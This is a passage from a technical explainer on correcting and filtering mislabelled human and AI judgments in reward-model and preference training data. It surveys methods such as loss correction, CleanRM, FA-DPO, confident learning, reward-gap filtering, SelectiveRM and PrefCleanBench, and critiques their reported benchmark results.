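- μ is the probability that a good answer gets the label 0.
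- ν is the probability that a bad answer gets the label 1.

If ℓ₁ is the ordinary loss when the label is 1 and ℓ₀ the ordinary loss when it is 0, the corrected losses are

corrected loss for a recorded 1 = [(1 − ν)ℓ₁ − μℓ₀] / (1 − μ − ν)

corrected loss for a recorded 0 = [(1 − μ)ℓ₀ − νℓ₁] / (1 − μ − ν)

With μ = 0.3 and ν = 0.1, a recorded 1 costs 1.5ℓ₁ − 0.5ℓ₀, and a recorded 0 costs about 1.17ℓ₀ − 0.17ℓ₁. A good answer gets the label 1 with probability 0.7 and the label 0 with probability 0.3, so its average loss is

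0.7 × (1.5ℓ₁ − 0.5ℓ₀) + 0.3 × (1.17ℓ₀ − 0.17ℓ₁) = ℓ₁

The ℓ₀ terms cancel, leaving ℓ₁, the loss a correct label would have produced. For a bad answer, the weights are 0.1 and 0.9, so the ℓ₁ terms cancel and the average is ℓ₀.

*Learning with Noisy Labels* (Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, 2013) proved this result for the case where all good items share one flip rate, all bad items share another, and the developer knows both. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) extended it to rates that vary between items. *CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, October 2026) applies the extended version to reward models.

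Unequal error rates can do harm even when each rate is the same for every item. Natarajan and colleagues show that unequal rates move the point at which a classifier switches from "bad" to "good". With μ = 0.3 and ν = 0.1, most recorded labels for an answer are 1 only if careful reviewers would call it good more than 67% of the time. An uncorrected judge would still rank answers in the right order, but it would reject many that deserve to pass.

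For comparisons, the two mistakes are usually the same one, a flipped preference, so ρ replaces both μ and ν. *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) introduced a corrected loss of this kind for DPO, assuming that flips are random.

A corrected loss can be negative. If the judge gives a good answer an 80% chance of being good, ℓ₁ is 0.22 and ℓ₀ is 1.61, so the corrected loss is −0.47 for a recorded 1 and 1.84 for a recorded 0. Their average, weighted by 0.7 and 0.3, is 0.22, which equals ℓ₁. But a judge that can memorise its training data can keep lowering the loss on a single recorded 1 by raising that answer's score without limit. Only contradictory labels on the same or similar answers prevent this. Loss correction therefore works best where there are many similar items, and *Understanding Instance-Level Label Noise* (2021) finds that it can fail on rare items, even with the right flip rates.

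*Forward correction* avoids negative losses by adjusting the judge's prediction. If the judge gives A a 90% chance of being the better answer and the flip rate is 20%, training compares the recorded label with a prediction of 74%. This method differs clearly from the corrected loss for comparisons when a record strongly contradicts the judge. With a reward gap of −2, the ordinary loss pushes the judge towards the record at 0.88 of full strength. At a flip rate of 20%, the corrected loss for comparisons pushes at 1.21, which other records have to balance, while forward correction pushes at only 0.23. Forward correction in effect treats a surprising label as a probable mistake, which helps when the judge is already mostly right but slows the correction of a judge that is wrong.

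### Why the flip rates are hard to find

Both methods need flip rates, which generally can't be determined for each item from the recorded labels alone. Suppose A wins 58% of the recorded comparisons with B. Careful reviewers might choose A 90% of the time, with 40% of the labels flipped, or 70% of the time, with 30% flipped, or 58% of the time, with none flipped. All three cases produce the same 58%, so collecting more labels of this kind can't distinguish them. Most training pairs have only one label, so even the 58% is unknown.

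Researchers deal with this by making extra assumptions or collecting extra labels. The most common assumption, according to *Instance-dependent Label-noise Learning under a Structural Causal Model* (2021), is that the flip rate depends only on the correct label and not on the item. This makes the rates much easier to estimate. If some answers are so obviously good that no careful reviewer would reject them, the share of them labelled 0 estimates μ for all good answers. *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification* (2026) makes the same assumption and states that it works in practice even when noise varies between items. But reviewers probably label obviously good answers most accurately, so a rate estimated from them may be too low for difficult answers.

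A weaker assumption is that similar items have similar flip rates. *Instance-Dependent Label-Noise Learning with Manifold-Regularized Transition Matrix Estimation* (2022) justifies this with evidence that people tend to put items that look alike in the same category, and so mislabel them in the same way. The assumption seems reasonable for blurred photographs, but less obviously so for the dates example, where the answers "44" and "45" look nearly identical though only one is wrong.

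Repeated labels can also help. *InstanT* (2023) restates a theorem that an item's flip rates are identifiable if and only if it has three informative labels, meaning labels that are at least somewhat related to the truth. Two aren't enough because a group of similar items has three unknowns, which are μ, ν and the share of items that are truly good. Two labels per item give only two independent facts, the proportion of items with two 1s and the proportion with exactly one. A third label adds a third fact. The theorem also assumes that the reviewers' mistakes are independent, so it doesn't apply if the same confident tone misleads all three.

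The remaining option is to use a trusted set, which is a small group of judgments that someone has checked carefully enough to use as a reference for the rest.

### CleanRM: estimating flip rates from a trusted set

In CleanRM, a small neural network reads each answer and predicts its two flip rates. The method then uses these rates to undo the flips on average, replacing the recorded label r, which is 0 or 1, with

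recovered label = (r − ν) / (1 − μ − ν)

With μ = 0.3 and ν = 0.1, a recorded 1 becomes 1.5 and a recorded 0 becomes −0.17. Neither value makes sense as a label on its own, but the corrected labels average to 1 for good answers and 0 for bad ones.

If the predicted rates are right, the recovered labels should look like the trusted ones. CleanRM compares the two using *optimal transport*, a way to measure how different two collections are. If one collection is heaps of sand and the other is holes with the same total volume, optimal transport finds the way to fill the holes with the least work, where moving sand further takes more work. That least amount of work is called the Wasserstein distance, and it is small when the heaps already lie close to the holes.

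Here the heaps are the noisy records and the holes are the trusted ones. The distance between two records is the difference between their labels plus the difference in content between their answers, as measured by a language model's internal representations. Without the content term, the method could get the overall share of good answers right while matching answers about cooking with answers about tax. Training adjusts the predicted flip rates to reduce the total distance between matched records. A second round of training then uses these rates in the corrected loss to fit the reward model.

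However, the published objective can favor predicting that no labels were flipped. Flip rates can't be negative, so the correction always turns a recorded 1 into 1 or more and a recorded 0 into 0 or less. This can only move labels further from the trusted labels, which are all 0 or 1. If the penalty grows with the distance between labels, as squared error does, it is smallest when the predicted flip rates are zero. The paper's proof that the estimates converge to the true rates avoids this problem by averaging over the possible recorded labels for an item, but in training each item has only one. The method also rescales the penalties within each batch of data, which may prevent the problem, but the proof doesn't cover this step.

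The experiments suggest that the predicted rates are useful anyway. Pan and colleagues used three datasets of scored answers, reduced the scores to good or bad, and treated the results as correct. They kept 5% of the training data as the trusted set and flipped labels in the rest, at rates that depended on another reward model's predictions. They then measured R², the share of the variation in the clean test labels that a judge's scores explained. (A negative value is worse than giving every answer the average score.)

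| Training method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | −0.187 | 0.383 | 0.652 |
| Corrected loss, one flip rate for all items | 0.100 | 0.423 | 0.689 |
| CleanRM's flip rates, forward correction | 0.232 | 0.444 | 0.735 |
| TrainRef, the best rival method | 0.291 | 0.470 | 0.771 |
| CleanRM | 0.343 | 0.483 | 0.803 |

Most of the improvement over using a single flip rate must come from letting the rates vary between items, since the loss is otherwise the same. CleanRM's lead over the best of the other methods is small on UltraFeedback, and it depends on the measure. By mean absolute error, which penalises large misses less heavily, several other methods beat CleanRM on each dataset. SelectiveRM, an earlier method from the same team, filters out suspect labels and came close to TrainRef without a trusted set.

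The trusted set could be smaller than 5% of the training data. On UltraFeedback, results levelled off when it reached about 3%. With a trusted set of 1%, R² stayed above 0.47 at a flip rate of 20%, the highest rate in these tests. For a dataset of 37,000 answers, roughly the size of HelpSteer, 1% would be about 370 checked labels.

Models trained with these judges also did better. After training with a CleanRM judge, Qwen3-8B answered 79.4% of the prompts safely in HarmBench, a test of resistance to harmful requests, compared with 66.5% after training with an ordinary judge. An AI judge decided which answers were safe.

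These tests favour the method because the flips were simulated and the trusted set was a random sample of the original labels, correct by definition. In practice, the people who check a trusted set make mistakes and may choose unusual items to check. The convergence proof also assumes that the neighbourhood of every item contains both truly good and truly bad answers, which is false for the many requests where all similar answers are fine. CleanRM handles labels on single answers but not comparisons, which the team leaves to future work.

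Loss correction also assumes that each item has a correct label. Pan and colleagues illustrate noise with a pair of answers, one giving practical help and the other reassurance. They suppose that the true preference is for practical help, so they treat a choice of reassurance as a flipped label, though a reviewer who made that choice would probably not consider it an error.

### FA-DPO: learning the flips from comparisons alone

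Xu and colleagues propose Flipping-Aware DPO (FA-DPO), a method for comparisons that needs no trusted set. Like ordinary DPO, it trains the answering model directly rather than a separate judge. They derive the same loss for a reward model but don't test it in their experiments.

FA-DPO uses forward correction with a flip rate ε for each pair:

loss = −log[(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p)]

Here p is the model's probability that the recorded choice is right. Logistic regression, a simple statistical model, predicts ε from the length of the two answers, the probability the language model assigns to their wording, and the scores the language model implies for them. For each, the regression uses the average over the two answers and the size of the difference. When ε is 0, the loss is the ordinary one. At 0.5, the pair has no effect on training. Above 0.5, training pushes the model towards the answer the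 reviewer rejected.

On HH Golden with 40% of the labels flipped, FA-DPO ranked 98.8% of test pairs correctly, compared with 58.6% for ordinary DPO. This result depends on how the researchers chose which labels to flip. They calculated each pair's flip probability with a formula of the same type as FA-DPO's flip model, then flipped every pair with a probability above 80%. FA-DPO used only the length features in these tests, but these explained 87% of the variation in the simulated flip probabilities. Real reviewers' mistakes are unlikely to be so predictable.

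Without simulated flips, the gains were smaller. On UltraFeedback, FA-DPO ranked 73.1% of test pairs correctly, compared with 68.2% for DPO and 70.8% for the best competing method. An AI judge preferred FA-DPO's answers to the starting model's 66.9% of the time, about the same as for DPO's answers (67.0%). UltraFeedback's labels come from GPT-4, so these results aren't direct evidence about human errors either.

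The loss above still has the identifiability problem, because replacing p with 1 − p and ε with 1 − ε leaves it unchanged. A model that reverses every preference therefore fits the data equally well, provided that most labels are also predicted to be flipped. FA-DPO relies on a warm-up to avoid such solutions. The answering model first learns from the labels as they are, on the theory that networks learn general patterns before they memorise mistakes, and this early model is then used to train the flip predictor. Without the warm-up, accuracy on HH Golden with 20% of labels flipped fell from 97–99% to 77–85%. The proof that the flip predictor converges assumes that the answering model already predicts the true preferences accurately, which is what the training is supposed to achieve.

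### When the estimated rates are wrong

Overestimating the flip rate is more dangerous than underestimating it. In the first example, A won 74% of the records, the true flip rate was 20%, and the correct reward gap was 2.20. Solving the flip formula for p shows what a judge would learn from other estimates:

| Estimated flip rate | Implied probability that A is preferred | Fitted gap |
|---|---|---|
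| 0% | 0.74 | 1.05 |
| 10% | 0.80 | 1.39 |
| 20% (correct) | 0.90 | 2.20 |
| 25% | 0.98 | 3.89 |
| 30% | 1.10 | no finite value |

Correcting the loss with a flip rate estimated 10 points too low still works better than not correcting it. If the estimate is 10 points too high, the implied probability exceeds 1, and training pushes the scores apart for as long as it runs. *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (2016) suggests a safeguard that amounts to lowering the estimated flip rates.

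Errors of this size are plausible. *Do We Need to Penalize Variance of Losses* (2022) attributes wrong estimates to small samples and assumptions that don't hold. Natarajan and colleagues deliberately misstated the rates by 10 to 40 points on six small datasets and found that accuracy usually changed little. But accuracy depends only on which side of the threshold a prediction falls, so a reward model's scores can become far too large or too small without affecting it. This matters if a developer uses the scores as rewards.

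The correction also becomes unstable as μ + ν approaches 1, because both formulas divide by 1 − μ − ν. With μ = 0.5 and ν = 0.4, the corrected loss for a recorded 1 is 6ℓ₁ − 5ℓ₀, so small chance variations in the data have large effects. Raising the estimate of μ to just 0.52 changes the loss to 7.5ℓ₁ − 6.5ℓ₀. When Natarajan and colleagues raised both flip rates from 20% to 40%, the accuracy of their corrected classifier fell from 83% to 57% on a heart disease dataset, but only from 88% to 83% on a thyroid dataset.

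If μ + ν is exactly 1, the label contains no information. For example, if μ = 0.6 and ν = 0.4, good and bad answers both get the label 1 in 40% of cases. No correction can recover a preference from such labels, so a developer who can identify them loses nothing by discarding them.

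## Finding and removing suspect judgments

An alternative to correcting the loss is to look for judgments that are probably wrong, then delete them, reverse them or give them less influence. Rechecking hundreds of thousands of comparisons by hand would be too expensive, so developers automate the search. Most detectors flag a judgment when it disagrees with a model's prediction. They differ in which model makes the prediction and how strong the disagreement must be.

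### Confident learning

The open-source library Cleanlab finds suspect labels by confident learning, a method that Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang published in 2021. For good-or-bad labels on single answers, it works as follows:

1. Split the data into, say, five parts. Train a classifier on four of them and use it to predict the labels in the fifth. Repeat until every answer has a prediction from a classifier that never saw its label.
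2. Take the answers labelled good and average the classifier's probability that they are good. This average is the threshold for "good". Do the same for "bad".
3. Count an answer as probably mislabelled if the classifier's probability for the opposite label reaches that label's threshold.
4. Use these counts to estimate how many labels are wrong, and flag about that many, starting with the strongest contradictions.

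Suppose the threshold is 80% for "good" and 65% for "bad". An answer labelled good counts as probably mislabelled if the classifier gives it at least a 65% chance of being bad. At 60% it doesn't count, even though the classifier rates "bad" as more likely than "good".

Pan and colleagues ran Cleanlab on five public datasets.

| Dataset | Who labelled it | Labels checked | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
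| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and a language model | 118,251 | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | People | 28,264 | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | A language model | 97,816 | 6.1% |
| Anthropic-HH (also called HH-RLHF) | People | 321,600 | 39.0% |
| SHP | People | 355,456 | 47.8% |

They treat these shares as estimates of how many labels are wrong. But a flag means only that a classifier confidently predicted the other label, and the classifier may be wrong. If it has learned nothing, its predicted probabilities and both thresholds are all about 50%, and the method flags roughly half of all labels. SHP's share is close to that. Its labels come from votes on Reddit comments, which can depend on things that don't appear in the text, so the labels may be hard to predict even when they are correct.

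Anthropic-HH has another problem. Its 321,600 labels are exactly twice the 160,800 comparisons in its training set, which suggests that the team split each pair into a "good" answer and a "bad" one. But reviewers only said which answer was better. A decent answer that lost to an excellent one would be labeled "bad", and a classifier that rated it good would contradict the label even though both the classifier and the reviewer were right. For comparison, Yeh and colleagues reversed 25% of the choices in their manual recheck.

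A low share doesn't prove that the labels are accurate either, because a classifier can learn a consistent labeller's habits, such as GPT-4's in UltraFeedback, whether or not those habits are good.

### The reward gap, averaged over several models

The natural test for a comparison is the reward gap, which is a reward model's score for the chosen answer minus its score for the rejected one. If the gap is negative, the comparison is suspect. A single model's gap depends partly on chance, such as the order of the training data. In *Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality* (2024), Wang, Zheng and colleagues therefore trained ten reward models on the same comparisons in different orders and averaged their gaps.

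In Anthropic-HH, the average gap was negative for about 25% of the training pairs, even though the models had trained on those labels. In one such pair, a user asks how to study efficiently for a test. The recorded choice is "That's a tough one", and the rejected answer is a paragraph of sensible advice. The average gap for this pair was −5.86, which under the Bradley–Terry formula means a 0.3% chance that a reviewer would prefer the recorded choice. At the other extreme, in a pair with a gap of 9.16, the chosen answer refuses to give out a singer's home address. In a pair with a gap of almost zero, both answers are versions of the same clarifying question about a running routine.

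To check the gaps, the team had GPT-4 relabel the validation set, then sorted the set by gap into groups of 500. GPT-4's labels matched 95.6% of the original labels in the group with the largest gaps, 54.4% where the gaps were near zero, and 16.4% in the group with the lowest gaps. If GPT-4's labels were right, reversing the original labels in the lowest group would correct about 418 of them and make 82 correct ones wrong.

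The team also sorted the training set by gap and trained a new reward model on each tenth. Models trained on the two tenths with the lowest gaps did worse than chance on the validation set, and models trained on the next two did no better than chance. The other tenths were useful, but the top tenth alone wasn't the best to train on, because the model fitted it quickly and then overfitted. The result for the lowest tenths is weaker evidence of wrong labels than it looks, because the team had selected those pairs for contradicting patterns learned from the whole dataset. A model trained only on them would probably contradict the same patterns in new data.

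Instead of deleting suspect pairs, Wang and colleagues convert the average gap into a *soft label*, a target probability between 0 and 1:

α = σ(average gap)

loss = −[α log p + (1 − α) log(1 − p)]

Here p is the new judge's probability that the recorded choice is right. The loss is lowest when p equals α, so training pulls the new judge's reward gap towards the average gap of the ten old judges. For the study-advice pair, the target for p is 0.3%, which nearly reverses the label. For the running pair it is 50%, so the judge learns to score the two answers equally. For the home address it is 99.99%.

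With this method, a reviewer's verdict influences the new judge only through its effect on the ten models. If someone reversed a single record after those models had been trained, its average gap would change sign, α would become 1 − α, and p would become 1 − p, so the loss would be unchanged. A reviewer who was right about an unusual pair therefore has little chance of outweighing the ten models.

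### Outside reward models and language models as checkers

A reward model trained on a dataset may have learned the dataset's mistakes, so a developer can use outside models to check the labels. Yeh and Li tested a committee of six public reward models from the top of RewardBench, a leaderboard for such models. The majority version flags a record if at least four of the six models score the rejected answer higher than the chosen one, and the unanimous version requires all six to do so.

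Suppose each model is right about 80% of pairs and the models' mistakes are independent. The majority rule would then catch 90% of wrong labels and flag 1.7% of correct ones. The unanimous rule would flag almost no correct labels but catch only 26% of wrong ones. The real committee is less reliable than this because its models' mistakes are unlikely to be independent. Three of the six are built on the same 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, and the other three on versions of Llama 3.

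A general language model can also find suspect judgments. Yeh and Li had the May 2024 version of GPT-4o score both answers from 1 to 10 for qualities such as accuracy, relevance and depth, with the answers in random order. They treated a record as suspect if the rejected answer scored higher. Checking all of Anthropic-HH with GPT-4o cost about $350, while the committee took under six hours on four H200 graphics processors. The prompt asked for the scores first and then an explanation, so GPT-4o couldn't work through a problem like the dates example before scoring it.

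### Training dynamics and mutual checking

The detectors so far use a finished model. In Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2025), in *Two Minds Better Than One*, the evidence comes from training itself. The team trained a reward model on Anthropic-HH for several passes and recorded the loss on each pair every time. They sorted the pairs into three groups:

- **Robust** pairs had a low, steady loss. Most pairs were of this kind.
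- **Non-robust** pairs had a high loss, and the model usually ranked them against the label.
- **Ambiguous** pairs had a loss that swung widely, and the model's rankings were close to random.

The team found that many ambiguous pairs were also hard for people to tell apart. They then trained separate reward models on the different groups and used each one to train a language model. The language model whose reward model learned only from robust pairs did better than the one whose reward model learned from the full dataset.

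Collaborative Reward Modeling, the team's method, trains two reward models side by side, because a judge that filtered its own training data by skipping the pairs with the highest loss could reinforce its own biases. If it had already learned to prefer neat tables, for example, it would skip records that favoured the plain correct answer, and its preference for tables would grow. For each batch of pairs, both models compute reward gaps, and each selects the pairs with the largest gaps for the other to train on. With an estimated noise rate of 20%, each selects 80% of the batch. The method also orders the pairs from easy to hard between passes, so that the two models improve at a similar pace.

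Zhang and colleagues tested this with a Llama model of about 3 billion parameters on three datasets, after randomly flipping some of the labels. The table gives the average percentage of test pairs that each reward model ranked correctly. "Loss correction" is the corrected loss from *Provably Robust DPO*, adapted for reward models.

| Labels flipped | Ordinary training | Loss correction | Collaborative training |
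|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4 | 74.1 | 76.9 |
| 20% | 67.8 | 70.0 | 74.2 |
| 40% | 63.4 | 62.3 | 68.2 |

Filtering beat loss correction here even though the flips were random, as the corrected loss assumes. A single model reviewing its own selections did worse than two models reviewing each other's. Some of the gain came from ordering the pairs, since removing that step also lowered accuracy. Two models trained on the same data can still share a mistake, and then neither will filter it out for the other.

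### SelectiveRM: leaving the costliest judgments unmatched

SelectiveRM, which Pan and colleagues presented at the ICML conference in 2026, builds the filter into the training loss. Like CleanRM, it uses optimal transport, but it has no trusted set. It matches the recorded labels with the judge's own current predictions, and it may leave some of them unmatched. Each training step goes as follows:

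1. A frozen language model turns each prompt and answer into a vector, *z*, that represents its content.
2. The judge predicts a score, r̂, for each answer.
3. For every record *i* and every prediction *j*, the method computes a cost: C_ij = ‖z_i − z_j‖² + ℓ(r_i, r̂_j). The first term is the difference in content, and the second is the loss between the recorded label r_i and the predicted score.
4. It finds the cheapest way to match a fraction κ of the records with predictions. Ordinary optimal transport would have to match all of them.
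5. It adds up the loss ℓ over the matches, weighted by how much of each record they use, and adjusts the judge to reduce it.

For example, five answers might have nearly the same content, with four labelled good and one labelled bad. If the judge gives each an 80% chance of being good, matching a "good" label with one of these predictions gives a loss of 0.22, and matching the "bad" label gives a loss of 1.61. If κ is 0.8, the solution with the lowest total loss matches the four "good" labels and leaves out the "bad" one, which then has no effect on this training step. Training repeats the calculation as the judge's predictions change, so a record left out early can return later.

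The developer must choose κ. Pan and colleagues set it to one minus the share of labels that Cleanlab estimates to be wrong. They tested the method on the same three datasets as CleanRM, with 20% of the training labels flipped. The table gives the mean squared error on unaltered test labels, where lower is better.

| Training method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.083 | 0.120 | 0.089 |
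| Matching every record | 0.067 | 0.116 | 0.072 |
| Matching a fraction, ignoring content | 0.065 | 0.109 | 0.062 |
| ILDE, the best rival method | 0.066 | 0.108 | 0.062 |
| SelectiveRM | 0.063 | 0.107 | 0.057 |

Much of the improvement came from leaving records out, since the version that ignores content did about as well as the best competing method. Language models trained with these judges benefited modestly. An AI judge rated 74.5% of Qwen2.5-7B's responses to HarmBench's harmful requests as safe after training with SelectiveRM, compared with 72.7% after ordinary training.

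These results are limited mainly by their use of artificial noise. The researchers had flipped about 20% of the labels themselves, so they knew roughly how many were wrong, and performance was best when κ was close to the true share of unflipped labels. They also chose datasets in which Cleanlab had flagged few of the original labels, so that the test labels could serve as a reference. The same rule would set κ to about 0.61 on Anthropic-HH and about 0.52 on SHP. SelectiveRM would then leave out nearly half of SHP at each step, based on an estimate that could mostly reflect a weak classifier.

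Pan and colleagues acknowledge that the method assumes correct labels are more consistent than wrong labels with the labels of similar answers. This is true by construction when labels are flipped at random, but it may not hold for mistakes people make.

### Random flips and realistic errors

Hallucination detection gives a more realistic test, because researchers can check answers against a reference text. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, built TRIVIA+, a set of 3,224 answers that language models wrote from reference texts, some of them very long. Up to six people labelled each answer, and the majority verdict on each sentence determined the final label. The task was hard: in training, individual annotators were right about 77% of the time. The team then made four noisy versions of the labels:

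- **Weak supervision** takes the labels from a language model.
- **Dissenting worker** picks an annotator at random and restores all of that person's labels that differ from the final ones, adding more annotators until enough labels are wrong.
- **Dissenting label** replaces randomly chosen final labels with a label from someone who disagreed.
- **Random flips** reverse labels regardless of who said what.

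The noise level was 15%, according to the paper, although it also gives the language model's labels an accuracy of only 74.9%.

This study leaves it unclear whether realistic errors do more harm in training than random ones. The paper's introduction says that realistic errors significantly hinder detection and random ones do not, but its results section reports no significant difference. Results from a fine-tuned Mistral model give some support to both claims. Its F1 score, which penalizes both missed hallucinations and false alarms, was 0.663 with clean labels and between 0.631 and 0.643 with noisy ones, and random flips lowered it as much as realistic errors did. But random flips did not reduce accuracy (73.2%, compared with 72.7% for clean labels), while the three realistic kinds of error lowered it to between 68.4% and 70.1%.

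The study also contains better evidence on how well a filter would work. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, agreed with 74.9% of the clean test labels. Flipping a label that the model had right lowers its agreement, and flipping one that it had wrong raises it. From its agreement with each noisy version, one can therefore work out how many wrong labels it would have caught if it had flagged every label it disagreed with. Taking the noise as exactly 15% gives these figures:

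| Simulated errors | Agreement with noisy labels | Wrong labels caught | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random flips | 66.4% | 78% | 35% |
| Dissenting label | 70.7% | 64% | 33% |
| Dissenting worker | 72.4% | 58% | 32% |

The model would catch over three quarters of random flips but little more than half of one annotator's actual mistakes. Chen and colleagues suggest this is because people disagree on difficult items, where models also go wrong, while random flips mostly affect easy items, where a wrong label stands out. If so, tests that use random flips, such as the one for Collaborative Reward Modeling, overstate how well filters catch real reviewers' mistakes.

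Even with random flips, about two thirds of the labels this model flags would be correct. A better model would raise fewer false alarms, and TRIVIA+ is unusually difficult. But any checker that is wrong more often than the reviewers will mostly flag correct labels.

### PrefCleanBench: deleting or reversing flagged pairs

Yeh and Li compared 13 cleaning methods on four datasets in their benchmark, PrefCleanBench. Ten of the methods come from five detectors, each used in one version that deletes flagged pairs and another that reverses their labels. Four of the detectors are the majority vote, the unanimous vote, GPT-4o and the average reward gap. The fifth compares how much the prompt helps a language model predict each of the two answers. The other three methods select pairs by their prompts or by how well the chosen answer follows from the prompt, without checking whether the label is correct.

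For each cleaned dataset, they first trained Llama3-8B to imitate the chosen answers, then trained it with DPO on the comparisons. A separate reward model scored each trained model's answers. The table gives the average reward, which can be compared only within a column.

| Method | Anthropic-HH | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
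| Majority vote, delete | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Majority vote, reverse | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
| Unanimous vote, delete | 6.28 | 4.05 | 3.27 | 5.21 |
| Unanimous vote, reverse | 6.84 | 4.02 | 3.20 | 5.37 |
| GPT-4o, delete | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
| GPT-4o, reverse | 5.77 | 3.99 | 5.75 | 5.30 |
| Reward gap, delete | 6.33 | 3.89 | 6.48 | 6.53 |
| Reward gap, reverse | 5.25 | 4.11 | 6.13 | 5.21 |
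| Keep 6,000 complex prompts | 6.72 | 4.00 | 7.03 | 6.52 |

Deleting suspect judgments beat reversing them in 16 of 20 comparisons, counting the fifth detector. Deleting also beat no cleaning in 13 of 20 cases, while reversing did so in only 3. Deleting by majority vote gave the highest average reward on every dataset. GPT-4o's deletions helped on three datasets but clearly hurt results on HelpSteer2, by far the smallest, with 8,677 training pairs.

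Counting correct labels doesn't explain why deleting flagged pairs should work better than keeping or reversing them. Suppose a detector flags 100 pairs and 60 of the labels are wrong. Reversing all 100 raises the number of correct labels from 40 to 60. If only 40 are wrong, keeping the labels as they are is better. Deleting all 100 pairs is better than both options only if the pairs do harm whichever way they are labeled.

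Yeh and Li read 50 HelpSteer2 pairs that the majority vote had flagged and 50 that it had kept. Many of the flagged pairs had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting, a vague question, or a request for product descriptions with no product data. Both answers to these prompts were usually generic or made up, and reversing the label couldn't fix that. Some of the other flagged labels were correct, so reversing them added new mistakes.

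On Anthropic-HH, the method that keeps only 6,000 prompts discards about 96% of the data without checking any labels, yet it beat every detector except the committee. This also suggests that much of what looks like removing reviewers' errors may be removing bad questions. Deleting the same number of pairs at random would have been a useful control, but none of the 13 methods does this.

Reversal has failed elsewhere, but Wang and colleagues report that both reversed and soft labels reduced the harm from the 20% of Anthropic-HH with the lowest gaps. Their detector may have found more genuine mistakes, such as the study-advice pair, and reversal fixes those.

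Yeh and Li's explanation for the committee's advantage over GPT-4o conflicts with their own majority rule. They attribute the advantage to pairs where both answers are harmful, arguing that GPT-4o has to pick one and so keeps about half of these pairs, while the committee's votes are mixed, so it is more likely to delete them. But the rule deletes a pair only if at least four of the six models vote against its label. If each model voted by coin toss, that would happen only 34% of the time, so the committee would delete fewer of these pairs than GPT-4o. Its advantage probably has another source, such as models trained specifically to rank answers.

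### How much to remove

A developer who ranks pairs by reward gap must also decide how many to delete. Yeh and Li state that the best share is between 20% and 30%, which matches earlier estimates of the noise in Anthropic-HH. Their own results for deletion by reward gap offer little support for a general rule:

| Share deleted | Anthropic-HH | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
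| None | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| 10% | 6.14 | 3.99 | 6.00 | 5.66 |
| 20% | 5.93 | 3.89 | 6.48 | 6.53 |
| 30% | 6.33 | 3.84 | 5.88 | 6.40 |
| 40% | 6.06 | 3.73 | 5.87 | 6.54 |

On UltraFeedback, each increase in deletion, starting from none, made the result worse. On the other datasets, results rose and fell with no clear peak. The researchers ran the same test with the detector that measures how much the prompt helps. Across both detectors and all four datasets, deleting 20% or 30% gave the highest average reward in only three of eight cases, while deleting 10% did so in four. The claimed range did better on the benchmark's other measure, GPT-4o's comparison of answers, where it won in five of eight cases.

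The right share of pairs to delete presumably depends on how many bad ones a dataset contains. UltraFeedback's labels come from one fairly consistent model, so deleting its lowest-ranked pairs may mostly remove good data.

### How far PrefCleanBench applies to judges

PrefCleanBench evaluates the answers of models trained on the cleaned data, not the accuracy of judges. Deleting suspect pairs, rather than reversing their labels, may help a judge less than it helped these models. Llama3-8B first learned to imitate the chosen answers, so a pair with two bad answers taught it to write a bad answer whichever one the label favoured. A reward model doesn't learn by imitation, so it could still learn something useful from such a pair if one answer were slightly less bad. Yeh and Li also acknowledge that, without verified labels, their benchmark can't measure how many wrong labels each method finds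 or how many correct ones it flags.

A committee of reward models chose the data and another reward model scored the result, so some of the committee's lead may come from preferences that reward models share. Yeh and Li repeated the scoring with two more reward models, and deletion by majority vote came first in six of the eight combinations of scorer and dataset. However, one of these two scorers belongs to the same family as a committee member, and it also rated the model trained on uncleaned UltraFeedback above all 13 alternatives.

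The GPT-4o comparisons count ties as successes, so a score above 50% doesn't necessarily mean that a model is better. Two equally good models that tied 30% of the time would each score 65%. On UltraFeedback, the model trained after deletion by reward gap scored 68% in GPT-4o's comparison with the model trained on uncleaned data, but its average reward fell.

The researchers also tried four deletion or reversal rates for the reward gap and the measures of how much the prompt helps, and reported the best result. When results vary as irregularly as those above, the best of four will often beat the baseline by luck. The committee did not have this advantage, which makes its lead more impressive, but some of its results are hard to explain. On PKU-SafeRLHF, deleting the pairs flagged by a majority raised the average reward from 6.32 to 8.48, while deleting only the unanimously flagged pairs among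 them lowered it to 3.27. It is hard to see why removing the most suspect pairs would do so much damage and removing more would undo it. The tables give one figure per setting, so readers can't tell how much the results would change if the researchers trained the models again.

With four other base models, the committee's majority-vote deletion raised the average reward every time on Anthropic-HH and PKU-SafeRLHF. On UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2, it raised the reward in only three of eight cases, and one of those gains was negligible.

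### Hard items and wrong labels

A negative reward gap or a high loss can mean that the reviewer was wrong, or that the item is hard and the model was wrong. In the dates example, a judge biased toward neat tables might score B, the answer with the wrong count, one point higher than A. The filter would then keep the reviewer's mistaken first verdict, which has a gap of 1, and delete the correct second verdict, which has a gap of −1. SelectiveRM could make the same mistake for a different reason, since a label that separates two answers as similar as "44" and "45" looks like an outlier.

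The damage is easy to overlook because filtering can improve the labels overall while removing the items a judge would learn most from. Suppose a dataset has 800 easy pairs, 5% of them mislabelled, and 200 hard pairs, 25% of them mislabelled. A checker ranks 98% of the easy pairs and 60% of the hard ones correctly, and its mistakes are unrelated to the reviewers'.

| | Easy pairs | Hard pairs |
|---|---|---|
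| Wrong labels deleted | 39 of 40 | 30 of 50 |
| Correct labels deleted | 15 of 760 | 60 of 150 |
| Share of all pairs deleted | 7% | 45% |
| Wrong labels among those left | 0.1% | 18% |

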